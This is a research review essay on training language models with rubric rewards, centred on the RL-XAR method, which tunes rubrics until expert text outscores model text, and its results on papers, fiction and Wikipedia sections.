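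References also show little about what a response should leave out. In a separate test, dropping every criterion about faults left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing useful criteria of this kind requires anticipating the model's typical mistakes, which don't appear in a good answer.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took the criteria in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* from published papers. A language model read each paper, described the problem it addressed, and wrote criteria for a good research plan. A second model kept ten of them. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote plans from the problem alone, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them against the criteria. Early runs produced much longer plans, so the researchers imposed a strict length limit. Machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plans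 for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the rubrics, which is better human evidence than most rubric studies provide.

Some of those criteria describe the paper's own solution, though. For the goal of improving the documentation of software tools, one criterion requires a trial-and-error method modeled on how people learn to use a tool. A plan that solved the problem another way would lose that point, even if it was better.

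Other criteria repeat requirements from the goal, so a model can meet them by paraphrasing the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce this overlap by taking the question from a paper's aims and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. They estimate the leakage of criteria into questions at 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets.

### Adjusting the rubric until experts win

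Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) began *Aligning Autoresearch* by showing that ordinary judges rank expert writing below a model's. They removed one section from a published computer science paper, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and asked a judge which was better. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. With an ordinary rubric, the model's section scored higher every time.

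The instructions for writing that rubric made this result likely, because they called for criteria naming the claims, methods and results that the section had to convey. A section therefore scored higher if it crammed in the whole paper than if it left most of the detail to other sections.

Li and colleagues call their remedy RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It works in a loop:

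1. A language model revises the instructions for writing rubrics so as to widen the gap between the average scores of expert text and model text.
2. Reinforcement learning trains the model on rubrics that follow the new instructions.
3. The search for a gap starts again with the trained model's text, and the loop ends when the search finds none.

The reviser receives the scores, the names and weights of the criteria, and the judge's short explanations, but not the texts. It is told to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons". In a first test, Li and colleagues tuned the instructions on eight papers and checked them on five others, using Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to write the competing texts. The experts started 4.2 points behind the model on a 10-point scale and were 2.76 points ahead at the best stage of tuning.

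Over the whole test, the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so about three quarters of the change in the gap came from marking the model down. RL-XAR put the experts ahead of the model, but the average expert section would still fail a rubric with a pass mark of 6.

The tuned instructions put 35% to 40% of the weight on keeping to the section's scope, and one minor detail from elsewhere in the paper caps the score for that criterion at 5 out of 10. This seems a sensible fix for a rubric that rewarded cramming. But the instructions also treat any mention of a paper's own method in its related-work section as a critical failure. The related-work section of *Aligning Autoresearch* mentions RL-XAR twice, and many good papers also mention their own method there to explain how it differs from earlier work. The rule therefore seems to reflect the habits of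 a few papers more than it reflects quality.

### Gains on papers, fiction and Wikipedia

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5, a 27-billion-parameter model, on about 2,240 sections from 561 papers. A much larger Qwen model judged the answers during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final test. The researchers tuned three sets of rubrics, each against the version of the model they had at the time. They trained on the first two sets and kept the third for testing. The scores in the table are relative to the expert text, which always gets 10.

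| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

Li and colleagues rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model first. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 comes from the first rubrics, which it had trained on. The two tie on the third set, which is a good result for a much smaller model, especially since the researchers had tuned those rubrics to expose its weaknesses.

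The first round raised the score on the first rubrics, but it lowered the score on the second from 10.4 to 7.0 and did not improve the score on the third. The second round reversed that drop. A developer who stopped after the first round and checked only the rubrics used in training would have judged it a clear success.

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and even the untrained Qwen model also score above the experts on the second rubrics. These rubrics detect the faults that the Qwen model picked up in the first round, but they aren't a general measure of expert writing.

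The fiction task gave the model about 2,500 words of a novel and asked for the next 300. Li and colleagues tuned and tested the rubrics on out-of-copyright novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners. They chose less widely read titles and dropped passages that a model could recite. The novelists scored 0.16 points higher than Muse Spark even on ordinary rubrics, which had failed on papers. Tuning the rubrics widened that lead to 2.77 points. Training then raised Qwen3.5's score from 2.8 to 8.2. The next best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8.

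That score comes from the same rubrics the model trained on, after a single round. With papers, a loss from the first round showed up only under the next set of rubrics, so the fiction result also needs to be checked against a new set.

The method worked worst on sections of highly rated Wikipedia articles. Qwen3.5 rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training. Li and colleagues suspect that the model or its training judge was too weak. The articles also cover less popular subjects, so a good section needs facts that a rubric can't supply and that a 27-billion-parameter model may never have learned.

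The judge matters as much as the rubric. When the untrained Qwen3.5 judged with the tuned rubrics, it scored Muse Spark's fiction 0.55 points higher than that of the prize-winning novelists.

The researchers themselves served as the human raters. Working blind, they compared the trained model only with its untrained version, and preferred the trained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on fiction. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced in September that they had solved the problem of "AI slop" (fluent but poor machine writing). Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the human evidence at the time consisted of these 38 judgments. The judgments are good evidence that training improved the model, but they don't show how it compares with the experts or with Claude. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favor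 their own model and don't fully capture expert quality.

### Two assumptions behind the gap

RL-XAR assumes that the expert text is better, but nobody asked readers whether they agreed. The assumption is easier to accept for novels by Nobel laureates than for the papers, because the expert examples used to tune the rubrics were the 13 out of 400 that Muse Spark had rated best-written. In the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, people also tended to prefer GPT-4's paper abstracts to the human ones. The judges who preferred the models' sections may have been right in some cases, and tuning would then have pushed the rubrics toward favoring the worse text.

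The method also assumes that the gap reflects quality, not just features that identify human text. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing papers of high, medium and low writing quality with GPT-5.6's sections. The human papers led by 1.39, 0.95 and 0.37 points respectively. A rubric that only detected human authorship should have given all three groups about the same lead, so this is decent evidence that the rubrics measure something more than authorship. But the quality ratings apparently came from Muse Spark too. And if GPT-5.6 writes at least as well as the weakest papers, the rubrics gave those papers their 0.37-point lead for sounding human.

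In the fiction experiment, the model's rubric score nearly tripled, but its resemblance to the novelists fell from 0.68 to 0.61 on a combined measure of 12 surface features, where 1 is a perfect match. Its sentences averaged 13 words before training and 27 after, while the novelists' averaged 17. It hardly used semicolons before training, and afterwards it used them almost 60% more often than the novelists did. Copying surface habits therefore can't explain the whole gain. But long sentences and semicolons are what one would expect from a caricature of old literary prose, and the rubrics didn't penalize it.

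Li and colleagues reduced this drift by multiplying the rubric reward by the resemblance measure. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the human passage's value, and fewer marks the further it is from that value. Sentences fell to about 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

### Scraped review comments as the expert side

Suppose a developer ran RL-XAR on the code review data, with "why do we need this" as the expert text and the full comment about the timing bug as the model's text. On the three-part rubric, the human comment scores 0 and the model's scores 1, so the gap (human minus model) is −1. The reviser has to make that gap positive, so it has to move away from criteria that reward comments for including a problem, a reason and a fix.

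It could easily find others. Scraped comments are often short questions, so the reviewers would score higher under a rubric that rewards comments for being brief and leaving the explanation to the code's author. The instruction to widen the gap only for reasons of quality offers some protection, but a language model could justify such a rubric as respect for a colleague's judgment. Training would then teach the model to ask short questions, and the loop would stop once the model's comments scored no worse than the scraped ones. The result would be roughly what plain imitation provides, at much greater expense to the developer.

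Li and colleagues expect that low-quality human writing would not produce useful rubrics against a strong model. A large gap that looks like success would be worse. Their test with weak papers doesn't rule this out, because it used rubrics they had already tuned on good papers.

Deriving criteria from each reference fails more directly. A rubric based on "why do we need this" might require a comment to ask what the pause is for. The full comment would fail that criterion because it already explains the bug and so doesn't ask.

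Before using either method, a developer could have readers compare the human and model answers without knowing which is which, and keep only the pairs in which readers preferred the human answer.

### A ceiling at expert level

Li and colleagues present RL-XAR as a route to superhuman writing, but the loop stops when experts no longer come out ahead. It can also waste the advantages that a model already has. Suppose experts score 9 for economy and 6 for completeness, while the model scores 5 and 8. If economy has weight w and completeness has the rest, the gap is

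w(9 − 5) + (1 − w)(6 − 8) = 6w − 2

The gap is largest at w = 1, so the best rubric ignores completeness. Training on it might raise the model's economy to 9 but lower its completeness to 6. No weighting would then put the experts ahead, so the loop would end with the model at their level, although it would have been better than the experts if it had kept its 8 for completeness. If completeness fell to 4 instead, the next search would find a gap and training could restore it, much as the second round did on papers, but the loop doesn't correct a drop that leaves the model at or above the experts' level.

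A model can still surpass a typical expert by meeting every criterion every time, since most people have lapses. It can also overshoot, as with the score of 11.3 on the first rubrics. But during tuning, those rubrics were tested only on whether they separate experts from a model that was supposed to be worse, so a score above 10 may not mean better writing.

Rubrics that don't use human answers have no such ceiling, but they also aren't checked against good human work, so a rubric that a prize-winning novelist would fail could go undetected. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) derive criteria from the writing request alone and show them to the model before it writes. Their 4-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench rose from 0.681 to 0.863, slightly above that of the much larger Kimi K2. WritingBench also generates its criteria from each request, so the result mainly shows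 that the model learned to meet criteria of that kind.

Another option is to learn from experts' judgments instead of their writing. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) trains its rubric writer on pairs of answers with a known preference. The rubric writer gets a reward of 1 if its rubric scores the preferred answer higher, and 0 for a tie or a reversal. The preferred answer can come from a person or a model, so the method doesn't assume that people write better. The paper treats telling the two answers apart and being faithful to the task as separate goals, and measures both.

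In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a language model turns an expert evaluator's scores into a rubric that a weaker judge can apply. The judge and the expert need to agree only on which answers in a group are better than the others, because those differences drive training. Such a rubric could reward answers better than any the expert could write, as long as the expert can still tell which of two answers is better.
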